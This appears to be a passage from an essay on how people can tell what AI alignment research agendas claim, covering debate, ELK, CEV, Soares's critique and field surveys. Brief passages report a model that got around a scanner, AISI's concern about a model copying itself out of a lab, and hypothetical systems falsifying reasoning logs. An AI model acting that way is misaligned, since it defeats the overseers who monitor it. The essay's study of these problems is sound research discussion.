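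The low marks support the view that no company has published a convincing plan. They are weaker evidence about what the companies have in private. A company with an excellent secret plan could get the same mark as one with no plan, and a company could raise its mark by publishing a better document without changing any of its research. That may be acceptable for an index meant partly to get companies to publish more. The overall letter grade also covers matters such as governance and present-day harms, so DeepMind finished slightly behind OpenAI even though DeepMind's 145 pages give a critic far more to examine than OpenAI's 2025 principles.

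### Why so much stays inside

Companies give several reasons for holding research back. OpenAI promised in 2022 to share its alignment research "when it's safe to do so". In "Core Views", Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. The same worry led MIRI to keep its results private.

For companies, safety reasons for withholding research are harder to separate from commercial interest. In its 2022 alignment plan, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model it had trained on human feedback, to those of a model 100 times larger. This alignment result would also have been valuable to a competitor. A company that withholds the next such result might be trying to prevent an AI race or to protect its product, and outsiders could not tell which from its silence.

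Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. OpenAI's July post described a model that worked out what a scanner checked for and got around it. Publishing exactly what a monitor misses could help the next model, or a human attacker, do the same. That is a reason to hide the monitor's settings, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't say whether it still intends to have AI do most of its alignment research, or what happened to the four-year goal.

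Some of what outsiders want to know may never have been written down, because researchers at a company can settle a question in a meeting. Outsiders then depend on whatever becomes public. Mowshowitz writes that Pachocki's essay followed leaks about changes to the design of OpenAI's models, and that Pachocki was hurrying to prevent misunderstandings about whether people could still monitor the models' reasoning.

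### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. On 23 September, Wallstreetcn carried a report that OpenAI would let third parties evaluate the safety of models still in training and development.

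An evaluator with real access could settle many questions of fact. For example, they could check the logs to see whether OpenAI follows its 30-minute rule for alerts. Fortune needed half a dozen anonymous sources to report that the Superalignment team hadn't received its promised 20% of computing power. An evaluator who could see the company's allocations might have found this out in an afternoon. They might also have asked what the 20% was a percentage of before people argued about whether OpenAI had delivered it.

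Access would help less with the claims in a research agenda. Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI read an internal plan that relied on people being able to check alignment research done by AI. The evaluator could confirm that the plan existed, compare it with the company's public statements, and look at any unpublished experiments, but would still have to judge whether those experiments were good evidence about far more capable systems. Researchers outside the company disagree about this. If only the evaluator could see the plan, they would have to take the evaluator's opinion on trust, as outsiders did with the confidential result in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI.

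Much therefore depends on the evaluator's terms. If the company chooses the evaluator and must approve publication, the evaluator can reassure the public but may not be able to warn it. Governments could set stronger terms, but Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, does not plan to. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute offers to help companies develop better practices and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Even an evaluator who is free to publish a verdict may have to leave out the reasons, because they can't explain a mistake in an unpublished plan without describing the plan.

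## Who may say what an agenda claims

In the earlier cases, critics often had several sources for one agenda, and the sources disagreed. Nguyen took a view about corrigibility from Christiano's own writing and then learned that he no longer held it. Ammann's account of Safeguarded AI leaves out the dangers that Dalrymple had given as reasons for the programme. A critic who runs into a conflict like this has to decide whom or what to go by. There are five plausible rules:

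1. Go by what the originator says.
2. Go by what the people now doing the work say.
3. Go by the published text, whatever its author now thinks.
4. Go by a summary that a proponent has endorsed.
5. Attack any claim that people rely on, whoever holds it.

### Originators and their successors

The originator is the natural person to ask because they know best what they meant. Asking Christiano worked for iterated amplification, but no single person could speak for MIRI's agent design research.

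Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018, while they were at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than either of them. Someone who can't analyse a chess position can still find out who is winning by watching two perfect players finish the game, without examining every other way it could have gone. The three authors proved that an idealised judge can similarly settle much harder questions by listening to debaters who play perfectly than by checking one system's answer alone.

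Christiano and Amodei had both moved on to other projects well before 2025. Irving went to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where in 2025 he and his colleagues published a revised case for debate. They had to address a problem Barnes described in 2020, that a system can win with a long argument containing a mistake nobody can find. In their new version of the game, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest system can then win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the result doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

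The researchers also promised less than the method would deliver under perfect play. According to AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of open research problems, methods like this one can show that a system will be honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. Some of the guarantees hold only if training comes close enough to the point where neither side could do better by changing its strategy. If ε is one in a thousand and the errors are independent, a system that makes 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one dishonest decision, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. That may be tolerable when the system is summarising papers. But AISI warns that a single error in automated AI research could let a model copy itself out of the lab, and it lists as an open problem how to restrict what systems can do in the fraction ε of cases where they may be dishonest.

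A critic who relied on the agenda's originators would have three people to ask, only one of whom had stayed with it. Relying on the people now doing the work gives a clearer answer. The critic should address the 2025 version and ask whether the new game removes the problem Barnes found.

Debate is a favourable example, though, because one of its originators is still involved. After OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and its leaders left, nobody was obviously entitled to say what had become of the 2023 plan. At ARIA, Ammann can decide what Safeguarded AI will do from now on, but not what Dalrymple claimed in 2024. The new thesis leaves out Dalrymple's hope of protecting humanity from rogue AI, but that doesn't make a critic who thought the hope unrealistic wrong. If a new director could also decide what the agenda used to claim, they could escape any refutation by revising the claim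 it was aimed at.

### An old paper with a warning at the front

Everyone can read the same published text, so nobody can accuse a critic who quotes it of making things up. Wentworth, for example, couldn't deny having called a claim "now basically proven", though he could explain why he had.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should want a superintelligent AI to do. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hoped to be, and to act where those wishes strongly agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop safely and visibly instead of guessing.

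He wrote at the start that the paper shouldn't go badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He later added in brackets that it had taken two days, but that the text "isn't too far from the mark".

Others have reported this as a much firmer disavowal. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately, because the essay had confused CEV as the first process an AI would use to decide what to do with CEV as a nice place to live. This matters to a critic who objects that life under such an AI would be stifling. That objection is to CEV as a place to live, and Yudkowsky could answer that he had allowed for the process to replace itself with something else entirely.

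The idea stayed in use despite the early disavowal. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still defines it with the 2004 wording. An encyclopedia article, *Coherent extrapolated volition*, covers both the disavowal and a newer academic proposal, "Coherent, Extrapolated and Clustered Volition", which is meant to reflect the moral preferences of different cultural groups.

Critics worked from the text too. *SIAI CV critique*, which responded to the proposal under its other name, "collective volition", objected that Yudkowsky hadn't made clear how the AI would recognise what people want. The critic also preferred a continuing exchange between people and the AI to computing a "final" volition in advance. A forum user later argued similarly that an AI that needs to know what people will want in 1,000 years should wait until then and ask them, but worried about attacking a caricature.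 Yudkowsky's paper partly answers this, because he wanted the AI to leave the options open and wait where humanity's future depends on choices it hasn't yet made.

Going by the text rewards critics for attacking positions their authors have abandoned. Such positions are easy to attack because nobody is still revising them. A critic could write a strong reply to CEV as a place to live without learning anything about what Yudkowsky has thought since the summer of 2004.

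But authors can do a lot about this with little effort. Dalrymple probably wrote the note at the top of his old forum post in a few minutes, while a critic might need days in the comment threads to discover the same thing. It seems fair to treat a text as current until its author publicly withdraws it, as long as the author says which part they are withdrawing. Yudkowsky's update was too vague for this, because readers learned that something had changed within two days, but not what it was or how much of the paper it affected.

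An old text is also the best evidence of what somebody used to claim, whatever anyone said later. Forum users have argued about whether MIRI has always considered the same part of alignment hard. In 2004 Yudkowsky ranked three parts by difficulty. He wrote that keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory, that choosing something nice for it to do was harder, and that the hard part was designing a framework in which the goal wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity.

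Critics who rely only on texts will spend their time on the people who publish most, a problem that notices and dates don't solve. They had plenty to attack in Wentworth's unfinished posts but have almost nothing to attack in Safe Superintelligence's short web page.

### Soares writes the other side's lines

A summary endorsed by a proponent should have the advantages of a text and of asking the proponent. This worked for Zhu's FAQ on iterated amplification, where Yudkowsky put off writing a long reply until he knew whether Christiano accepted the FAQ. But a critic of a whole field would need a great many endorsements, and Nate Soares of MIRI decided getting them wasn't worth the time.

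In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) argued that almost nobody was working on what he considered the central problem. He expected an AI's abilities to start generalising very rapidly at some point, which he called a "sharp left turn", while the training that had kept it aligned would not generalise nearly as well. He sorted about 15 approaches by whether they would help with this problem. For many of them, he wrote a short dialogue between himself and an imaginary proponent. He labelled one proponent a possibly mischaracterised version of the real person. Another stood in for Christiano, who had been on holiday the last time Soares tried to understand his project.

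Many of the people whose work he had described answered in the comments. In at least six replies, covering five of the approaches, they said he had got something wrong.

| Approach | Soares's description | The correction | Effect on his conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (two replies) | If AI systems were truthful, people could ask them whether they were plotting anything | Truthfulness was never meant as a plan for the central problem | Little, since both co-authors agreed they weren't trying to solve it |
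| Eliciting latent knowledge | A second system reports when the first begins to contemplate deception | The team doesn't rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because it might not know | Little, since the project wasn't intended to deal with a sharp left turn |
| Concept extrapolation | The AI asks people to label ambiguous data | This is a minor part of the method | His objection may miss the main part |
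| Natural abstractions | Wentworth was mostly working on an account of human values | He had never spent much time on that, and was mostly studying how minds represent abstractions | Soares had written that nobody was spending much time on this approach, one of the few he thought might help |
| Richard Ngo's general outlook | Ngo doesn't see why Soares is worried | Ngo shares the worry but doesn't see why Soares is so confident; he gives Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% | They disagree about how likely the problem is, not whether it is possible |

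Rohin Shah, whom Soares had discussed together with Ngo, replied that he mostly agreed his plans didn't deal with a sharp left turn, because he thought one was unlikely. Another researcher complained that Soares had left his work out. A reader guessed that if MIRI had made alignment harder by misdirecting the field, one likely way was by repeatedly misrepresenting Eric Drexler's ideas about dividing AI into separate services.

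The confusion was mutual. Shah found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so sure that a sharp left turn was coming, and Christiano wanted more concrete examples of the difficulty. One Truthful AI co-author didn't clearly see what the central problem was, so preferred to work on other things that might help. The co-author accepted that Soares could criticise this choice, but not "the charge of missing the point".

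A commenter said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quotations. They argued that a critic who quotes can at least reason carefully about what the author wrote, even with the wrong idea of the author. Quotation would probably have helped with at least two of the five approaches. The other Truthful AI co-author corrected Soares by quoting the paper's appendix on alignment, and the reply about latent knowledge cited a section of the project's published report.

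Soares did check one section in advance. He couldn't understand Stuart Armstrong's views from his public writing, so he sent the section on concept extrapolation to Armstrong and a colleague, who asked him to use quotations. Armstrong was still unhappy with the published version. He apologised for having "again failed to communicate" and said he had repeatedly tried to play down the part about asking for labels. A critic can use the right quotations and still give a minor point too much weight.

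Editing that section took so long that Soares decided the others weren't worth the same treatment, and he relied on commenters to correct him. The time required is the main practical weakness of relying on endorsed summaries. An endorsement may also represent only the view of the person who gives it. The Truthful AI co-author who said that the paper hadn't been aimed at the central problem could only add that the other authors would probably agree.

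### A position that other people assembled

Students usually learn that Niels Bohr was the main author of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, but he may never have held the position taught under that name. On the standard account, measuring a particle makes its wave function, the mathematical description of all the possible results, collapse to a single one.

The philosopher of science Don Howard disputed this history in "Who Invented the 'Copenhagen Interpretation'?" (2004). He argued that Bohr didn't use collapse to explain measurement and gave the human observer no privileged role. In Howard's account, Werner Heisenberg was chiefly responsible for inventing the single Copenhagen view in the mid-1950s. Others then promoted the idea of a single view for their own purposes, including David Bohm and Karl Popper, who both opposed that view.

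The argument for letting critics attack any claim that people rely on is that it matters whether the claim is right, whoever thought of it. If Howard is right, a critic who asked Bohr about collapse would have learned that it wasn't his view, and might have concluded that there was nothing to refute, even though many physicists came to believe something like it. Chan warned that he had probably misrepresented shard theory's founders in a few places, but if readers adopt a thesis from his list, it deserves an answer even if Turner never held it.

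According to Howard, opponents of the Copenhagen view helped create the position they were attacking. Goertzel risked doing the same when he built the Singularity Institute's argument out of four premises, though he was open about having built it.

A critic can reduce the risk of attacking a position nobody holds by naming someone who relies on the claim. Rice and Manheim attributed the argument from prediction to Wentworth rather than to MIRI, so readers knew whose view an objection would affect. A critic who can't find anyone to name may have invented the claim in order to refute it.

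### Can a proponent reject every criticism?

Critics have good reason to worry about letting proponents say after the fact what they meant. If Ada defends log-keeping, she could answer every objection Ben makes with "that isn't my view", and he could never show that her agenda has a flaw.

Ada is the final authority on what she believes now, but not on what she wrote two years ago or on whether her argument works. If she says she never had Ben's method in mind, he should believe her and ask which method she did have in mind. Until she answers, he can fairly report that she has proposed no method. She can keep rejecting his versions, but her agenda looks emptier each time she does so without offering her own.

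All six people who corrected Soares gave at least an outline of the right description. Three said their work wasn't aimed at his problem, which was close to what he had been arguing. But this was a friendly discussion between colleagues, and a proponent whose funding was at stake might have been less forthcoming.

A proponent's answers may also each be reasonable but conflict with one another. Christiano's answer to one difficulty, for example, seemed to Yudkowsky to make another worse. Asking a proponent to confirm each answer separately won't reveal the conflict. The critic has to collect the answers and ask about them together, as Rice did when he reduced the case for MIRI's research to five claims and asked which combination its proponents accepted. A proponent can still change an answer later, but everyone can then see what else has to change with it.

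The timing of a proponent's denial also matters. If Ada had disowned the student's summary before Ben criticised it, he would have had little reason to doubt her. A denial that comes only after a good objection is weaker evidence, though it may still be true. Christiano, for example, had no obvious reason to avoid defending the view he disowned to Nguyen.

### Funding, refuting and joining

The rule a critic should use depends on their purpose. A funder is paying for future work, so it should ask the people who will do that work what they expect it to achieve. Old texts can badly mislead a funder, as ARIA's thesis did in the months when it still described a project ARIA had cancelled.

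A funder shouldn't rely on conversation alone. Open Philanthropy talked with MIRI's staff at length and still wasn't confident that it understood the research, while Dewey's written summary got useful corrections from Soares within a few comments. Unlike most critics, a funder can require a written statement as a condition of the grant. When the researchers ask for more money, the funder should go by that text, even if they have since changed their minds. They may have had good reasons for the change, but they should have to explain those reasons to the funder.

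A critic of an agenda first has to decide whether to refute a person's past claim or an idea people still hold. For a past claim, they should quote the text and give its date. For an idea, they should use the best version available, preferably an endorsed summary, and name somebody who relies on it. An objection to ARIA's £18 million machine-learning project might still show that Dalrymple was too optimistic in 2024, but it is no longer a reason to doubt the work ARIA is funding.

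People who want to join the work need the version that the researchers now use. Collins's study of laser builders suggests that newcomers may also need to spend time with those researchers. A student who learned about debate only from the 2018 paper might spend a year on a form of the game that AISI has since replaced. AISI recommends that paper and two later ones, and reading all three makes it easier to see why the researchers changed the game. AISI also lists questions on which it knows of no earlier work, such as whether some learning rate would guarantee that training ends with honesty as the best strategy. A newcomer could start on that question without first learning what Irving, Christiano and Amodei each think of debate today.

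## Whether FAQs, living documents and numbered versions help

Newcomers, funders and critics may want different versions of an agenda, but they all need a written one. Whoever writes it may find that the claims are scattered over many posts or out of date, that readers are using a summary no proponent has accepted, and that some of the reasons were never written down.

The earlier cases give mixed results. Zhu's FAQ gathered Christiano's claims and he endorsed it, but a year later readers were still trying to reconcile his older posts. Wentworth updates his views in yearly editions of "The Plan", although readers of the latest one have to go back two years for the full argument. ARIA's numbered thesis continued to describe a project for about six months after it was cancelled. The numbered editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let anyone check that the company had dropped a pledge.

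### Pages that authors keep revising

A living document, which its authors revise in place, seems the obvious way to keep a statement of an agenda up to date. Arbital was an ambitious attempt at one. Alexei Andreev led the small company that built the site, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages on alignment, giving each idea its own page with links to related ones. This brought scattered ideas together, and since Yudkowsky was explaining his own views, nobody had to ask whether he endorsed what his pages said.

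A living document depends on its host as well as its author. The company behind Arbital changed direction more than once and stopped developing the site in 2017, but the pages stayed online and people kept linking to them. Until LessWrong's team copied the pages into the forum's own wiki in 2025, readers who followed those links found what looked like a current reference work, though hardly anyone was maintaining it.

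Steven Byrnes uses a simpler method for his series of 15 posts on the safety of brain-like AI, which he published in 2022 and has since revised. He gives the date of the last revision at the top and keeps a change log at the bottom, so readers of the 2022 text can find the main changes without comparing the two versions.

A change log is less useful to people who never read the first version. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, admitted that they hadn't read the whole series when they summarised it. Two years later another survey left Byrnes out, and he replied with a link to a new post on his year's work and his plans for 2025. A dated post like that suits readers who don't have time for the whole series.

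### "v0.9" and "v1"

In June 2019, Stuart Armstrong posted "Research Agenda v0.9", a plan to combine a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). The version number suggested that version 1.0 was nearly ready, but none appears to have followed.

By 2022 Armstrong was at a new company, Aligned AI, working on a problem that Larsen and Lifland illustrate with an image classifier. If every lion in the training photographs is in a desert and every husky is in snow, the classifier may learn to tell sand from snow instead of lions from huskies. Armstrong planned to generate every interpretation that fits the data and then pick a safe one. This work may well have grown out of the 2019 agenda, since both involve inferring what people want from incomplete evidence. But a critic waiting for version 1.0 could easily have missed the new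 work.

Gordon Worley published his "Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1" in March 2020. About a year later, he recommended it to researchers who were looking for posts to review, but mentioned that he had not pushed the work forward much since. Other things had drawn him away, and further progress needed a specialisation he didn't have. No later version appears to have followed. A critic would want to know about Worley's update before spending weeks on version 1, but he gave it in a comment under somebody else's post.

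A version number such as "v1" shows the order in which an author wrote things, but not whether the author is still working on them. Worley could easily have made this clear by adding "paused since 2020" to the title.

### A report with its own counterexamples

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center published "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a long report. Christiano wrote it with his colleague Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and they wanted people to attack it.

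Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Thieves might fool the cameras by putting a picture of the diamond in front of them. The AI might know this even though the people watching the screen still see a diamond. The researchers want to train another part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that tells them what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that tells them what a person watching the screen would believe. Training can't distinguish the two, and it may favour the second, because a person's beliefs are simpler to model than the AI's.

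"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is structured as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would produce a dishonest one. The builder then has to try something else. Readers who think of an objection can therefore check whether the three researchers had already raised it and what they tried next.

In early 2022 the centre invited outsiders to play as builders and offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good proposal. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,400 per proposal received, not counting the time staff spent reading them. None of the entrants solved the problem, but they were at least working on the same one as the centre.

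The report is a canonical statement of one problem, but readers still had to work out how it fitted into Christiano's wider plans. Later that year, Larsen and Lifland explained the trouble with the reporter in a few sentences. Their only account of the reasons for the work was that "Paul's plan seems to be" to produce a minimal AI that could help with safety research.

Critics of a whole movement have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer people who say that their work on AI will destroy the world, but found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They settled on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case. The book gives critics a fixed text, but Shah and Ngo had both told Soares that they doubted his account of the danger, so refuting the book would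 not refute them. In another forum discussion of the book, readers couldn't agree whether it contained the best version of its argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares had made the same points elsewhere.

### Asking the author aloud

Interviews can bring out things an author didn't think to write down. On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan questions one researcher at length about their work and publishes a transcript. He knows the field but doesn't work alongside his guests, so he can ask about a step that they and their colleagues stopped discussing years ago. Unlike the reader of a paper, he can also ask again if the answer isn't clear.

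Interviews can bring out knowledge that hasn't been written down. They are much less useful for knowledge that a guest is withholding, because the guest can decline to answer, and they reveal tacit knowledge only if the guest can put it into words. Guests also improvise their answers, so it would be unfair to base a refutation on the exact wording of one answer.

Interviews also go out of date, because nobody corrects the recording when the guest changes their mind. The host has to prepare and both people have to spend an afternoon on the interview, but a full written statement might take months.

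### Surveys as registers

A few people have tried to describe every agenda in the field. Readers can use these third-party surveys to look up which agendas exist and who is working on them.

Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on 24 approaches, roughly three hours on each. They warned that the people they described had not endorsed the summaries, and said they were relying on Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. This worked at least twice. They partly rewrote their entry on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented, and corrected another entry after hearing from Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. They kept their opinions separate from their descriptions and put question marks beside their guesses, including their guess about the main problem Anthropic was working on.

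Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, and a co-author began a larger survey in November 2023, which they called a "shallow review". They warned that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and readers soon found some. For example, the survey credited one researcher with a $68,000 grant, and the researcher replied that they had received nothing.

Another reader noticed that the survey listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of Dalrymple's open agency architecture, although Soares had said in it that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), listed the same link as a critique, and the reader pasted in the same correction. In both years, anyone who used the survey to look for objections to Dalrymple's plan would have found a friendly summary.

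Each entry in the 2024 survey took about an hour. Some reviewers were asked to comment on the draft, and a few of their replies appear as notes. In one, Nora Ammann explained that she usually thought about Safeguarded AI in terms of which states of the world people define as safe or unsafe, rather than which futures they prefer. Notes like this help in the same way as Christiano's comments in Nguyen's account.

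More corrections came after publication. Alex Altair wrote that his group had a new name, which he had not yet made public, and that it was wrong to describe him as planning for the worst case. Chris Lakin said that one entry linked to "a very old post" and needed only one sentence to name the post that "should be the canonical link".

For the 2025 edition, Leech's company, Arb Research, covered about 70 agendas and spent around two hours on each. It sent a draft of about 80 pages to ten friends in the field, and later asked 50 researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. It also thanks Wentworth, Turner, Ammann and Byrnes, among others, but readers can't tell whether Wentworth approved the entry on natural abstractions or just suggested a paper for it. The entry has fields for the theory behind the work, researchers' names, critiques and recent papers, but none for the agenda's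 current statement or for anyone's endorsement.

Some mistakes got past all those reviewers. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), someone evidently from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that the company's entry listed three of its papers and posts under invented titles. The links were correct, but the titles were plausible mixtures of the company's usual themes. The entry also cited a critique that didn't exist. The commenter blamed a language model. Arb Research had used such models to sort and format material, one simple task at a time, and thought it had watched the results closely. An invented critique does more harm than a missing one, because it suggests that somebody has already examined the agenda.

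The survey sometimes had to include claims that no particular person had made. One of its largest entries covers the routine work of improving a model by adjusting its outputs, which it estimates occupies more than 500 people and describes as "leaderless". In 2023 Leech and his co-author listed what this work takes for granted under the label "imputed assumptions", for example that an AI will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt and that it will learn roughly human concepts. Most of the list reappears in the 2025 edition under the heading "general theory of change", without the word "imputed". A new reader could easily take it for what those 500 people believe, though it began as two surveyors' guess at their assumptions.

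A register has one advantage over anything a proponent writes, because an outsider can record what is missing. In its entry for OpenAI, Arb Research recorded two absences more plainly than OpenAI ever has. It wrote "None" beside "Public alignment agenda", followed by a note that one OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, offers personal views, and it noted that the Superalignment team had no named successor.

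### Who would approve the entries?

In a comment on the 2023 survey, a reader suggested turning it into a community wiki where researchers could provide "endorsed representations of their own work". But the reader thought somebody would have to keep out contributions from random people, and that it would be hard to agree on "a way to declare legitimacy". The reader's alternative was a page where researchers described their work in comments and everyone else voted on how legitimate each research programme seemed.

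Voting would probably make things worse, because readers would mark down agendas they thought hopeless, and critics most need accurate accounts of the agendas they reject.

Another reader proposed asking researchers for statements of one to five pages. Each researcher would own the document on their work, and a maintainer would remind them to update it. This avoids most of the difficulty, because people who think natural abstractions are a dead end can still agree that Wentworth is entitled to describe the agenda. MIRI's researchers could have signed separate statements for their separate arguments. But the scheme wouldn't work for a leaderless agenda, because nobody is entitled to sign a statement on its behalf.

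The maintainer could also give a neglected document to somebody else. That would keep it current, but the new owner could drop the claims that critics had attacked, a problem that Ammann's succession also raised at ARIA. The document would have to show who signed each edition, and the old editions would have to stay available.

### What it costs to read an agenda properly

A commenter on the 2023 survey had written a critique of someone else's agenda about three times, and each took around 100 hours. That was the time needed to state the disagreement clearly, without resolving it. This is one person's estimate, but Dewey and his colleagues spent a similar amount of time on MIRI.

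| Kind of reading | Hours for each agenda | Hours for 70 agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | About 1 | 70 |
| 2025 survey | About 2 | 140 |
| Larsen and Lifland's overview | About 3 | 220 |
| Critical write-up | About 100 | 7,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 7,000 hours is nearly four years of full-time work for one person. By then the first agendas on the list would have changed. The 2025 survey took about a fiftieth of that time per entry, which helps explain why listing agendas was much easier than judging them.

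Proponents could reduce the total, because much of each critic's time goes on finding out what the agenda is. Suppose a proponent needs 40 hours to write a short statement, and it saves each critic 25. The statement has saved more time than it cost once a second critic uses it. In general it pays when

number of critics × hours saved by each > hours spent writing and updating

Many agendas may never attract two serious critics. Arb Research found technical critiques "somewhat rare", though it thought it had probably missed a lot. Perhaps few people care enough to write one, in which case a careful statement would be wasted effort. But the 100 hours may also put people off, and then a statement might bring in critics who would otherwise never have started.

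### Does this favour work that is easy to explain?

In the discussion where Worley recommended his agenda, one participant worried about "excessive selection pressure towards paths that are clear and simply justified". If funders and colleagues expect a neat statement, a researcher with a promising hunch may drop it for a project that is easier to defend.

The surveys suggest that some of this selection already happens. The 2024 edition leaves out any research that "doesn't have a manifesto". For 2025, Arb Research tried to include early work that was hard to explain, but said it had mostly failed to do so. The 2024 authors hoped funders would use their survey to see who already had money, so leaving somebody out could affect funding decisions.

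The participant who raised the worry also partly answered it, saying that early review seemed useful where an agenda already relies on specific assumptions and arguments. This is a sensible distinction. Wentworth had called a claim "basically proven", so it was fair to ask for the proof. Someone who is only exploring can write "I think this is worth a year, and I can't yet say why", which is clear and makes no claim that needs defending.

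It is unclear whether anyone would fund a project on the strength of that sentence. A funder who ranks applications by how persuasive they are will favour the projects that are easiest to explain, whatever format it asks for. The objection is a good reason not to grade researchers on their statements, but a weaker reason not to have statements. Critics who can't find a claim tend to invent one, and attacks on an invented version of a hunch don't make the hunch any safer.

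### How engineers and doctors mark old documents

Since 1969, internet engineers have published protocol specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. They don't change the text of an RFC after publication. When they replace a protocol, they publish a new RFC that lists at the top the ones it makes obsolete. For example, RFC 8446, which set out a new version of the encryption behind secure websites in 2018, lists the 2008 version. The official index also links obsolete RFCs to their replacements, so a reader who finds the 2008 version can find the newer one.

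Unfinished proposals circulate as drafts that expire after six months unless someone renews them. Under such a rule, Worley's version 1 would have expired within a year, and Armstrong's version 0.9 would not have continued to look nearly finished.

The early RFCs also show that a numbered document need not be definitive. Under one of the first, notes were to be "timely rather than polished" and could be as short as one sentence. Ada might find it easier to publish her views on those terms than to write the complete statement she has been putting off.

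Engineers track protocol versions partly because two machines built to different versions may be unable to communicate. Alignment researchers don't have this reason, and they don't have committees that decide which version is official. But an author can mark their own old post as obsolete without a committee. For example, OpenAI could have written "This replaces our plan of August 2022" at the top of its 2023 Superalignment announcement.

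A more limited lesson comes from systematic reviews in medicine, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question using a method set in advance. Shojania and colleagues examined 100 such reviews in 2007 and found that 23 needed updating within two years, including 7 that already needed it when they were published. Some researchers now run living systematic reviews, searching for new studies on a fixed schedule and adding the results as they appear.

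Because the method is public, a second team can take over such a review if the first one leaves. But an agenda changes mostly when its proponent changes their mind, which a literature search won't reveal. Alignment researchers could still copy the fixed schedule and the practice of announcing when a review is no longer being updated.

### A minimum statement

A useful statement could fit on one or two pages. Ada's statement on log-keeping would need six things:

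1. **A number, a date and what it replaces.** "Version 3, March 2026. This replaces my thesis, whose training method I no longer defend."
2. **The names of the people who accept it, and any exceptions.** "I accept all of this. Two of my colleagues accept everything except claim C."
3. **The claims, labelled so that critics can refer to them.** "A: Hidden reasoning is the main danger. B: We should train systems to log their reasons. C: A system trained this way gains nothing by falsifying its log."
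4. **The conditions that the plan depends on.** "C fails if a system can plan far enough ahead to profit from a false log. I have tested only systems that can't."
5. **What is missing, and why.** "I am withholding one training technique because it might make systems more capable. I haven't had time to write up my tests. I also suspect that longer logs are more honest, but I can't say why."
6. **Whether the work is active, and when the statement expires.** "Active. If I haven't renewed this by March 2027, assume that I have stopped."

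With this list, Ben could go straight to claim C and ask what happens when a system plans further ahead than the ones Ada tested. He would also learn from the fifth item how much of the missing material he could get. He could get the test results by asking, but he shouldn't expect to get the technique, and he might have to work beside Ada to understand her suspicion about longer logs.
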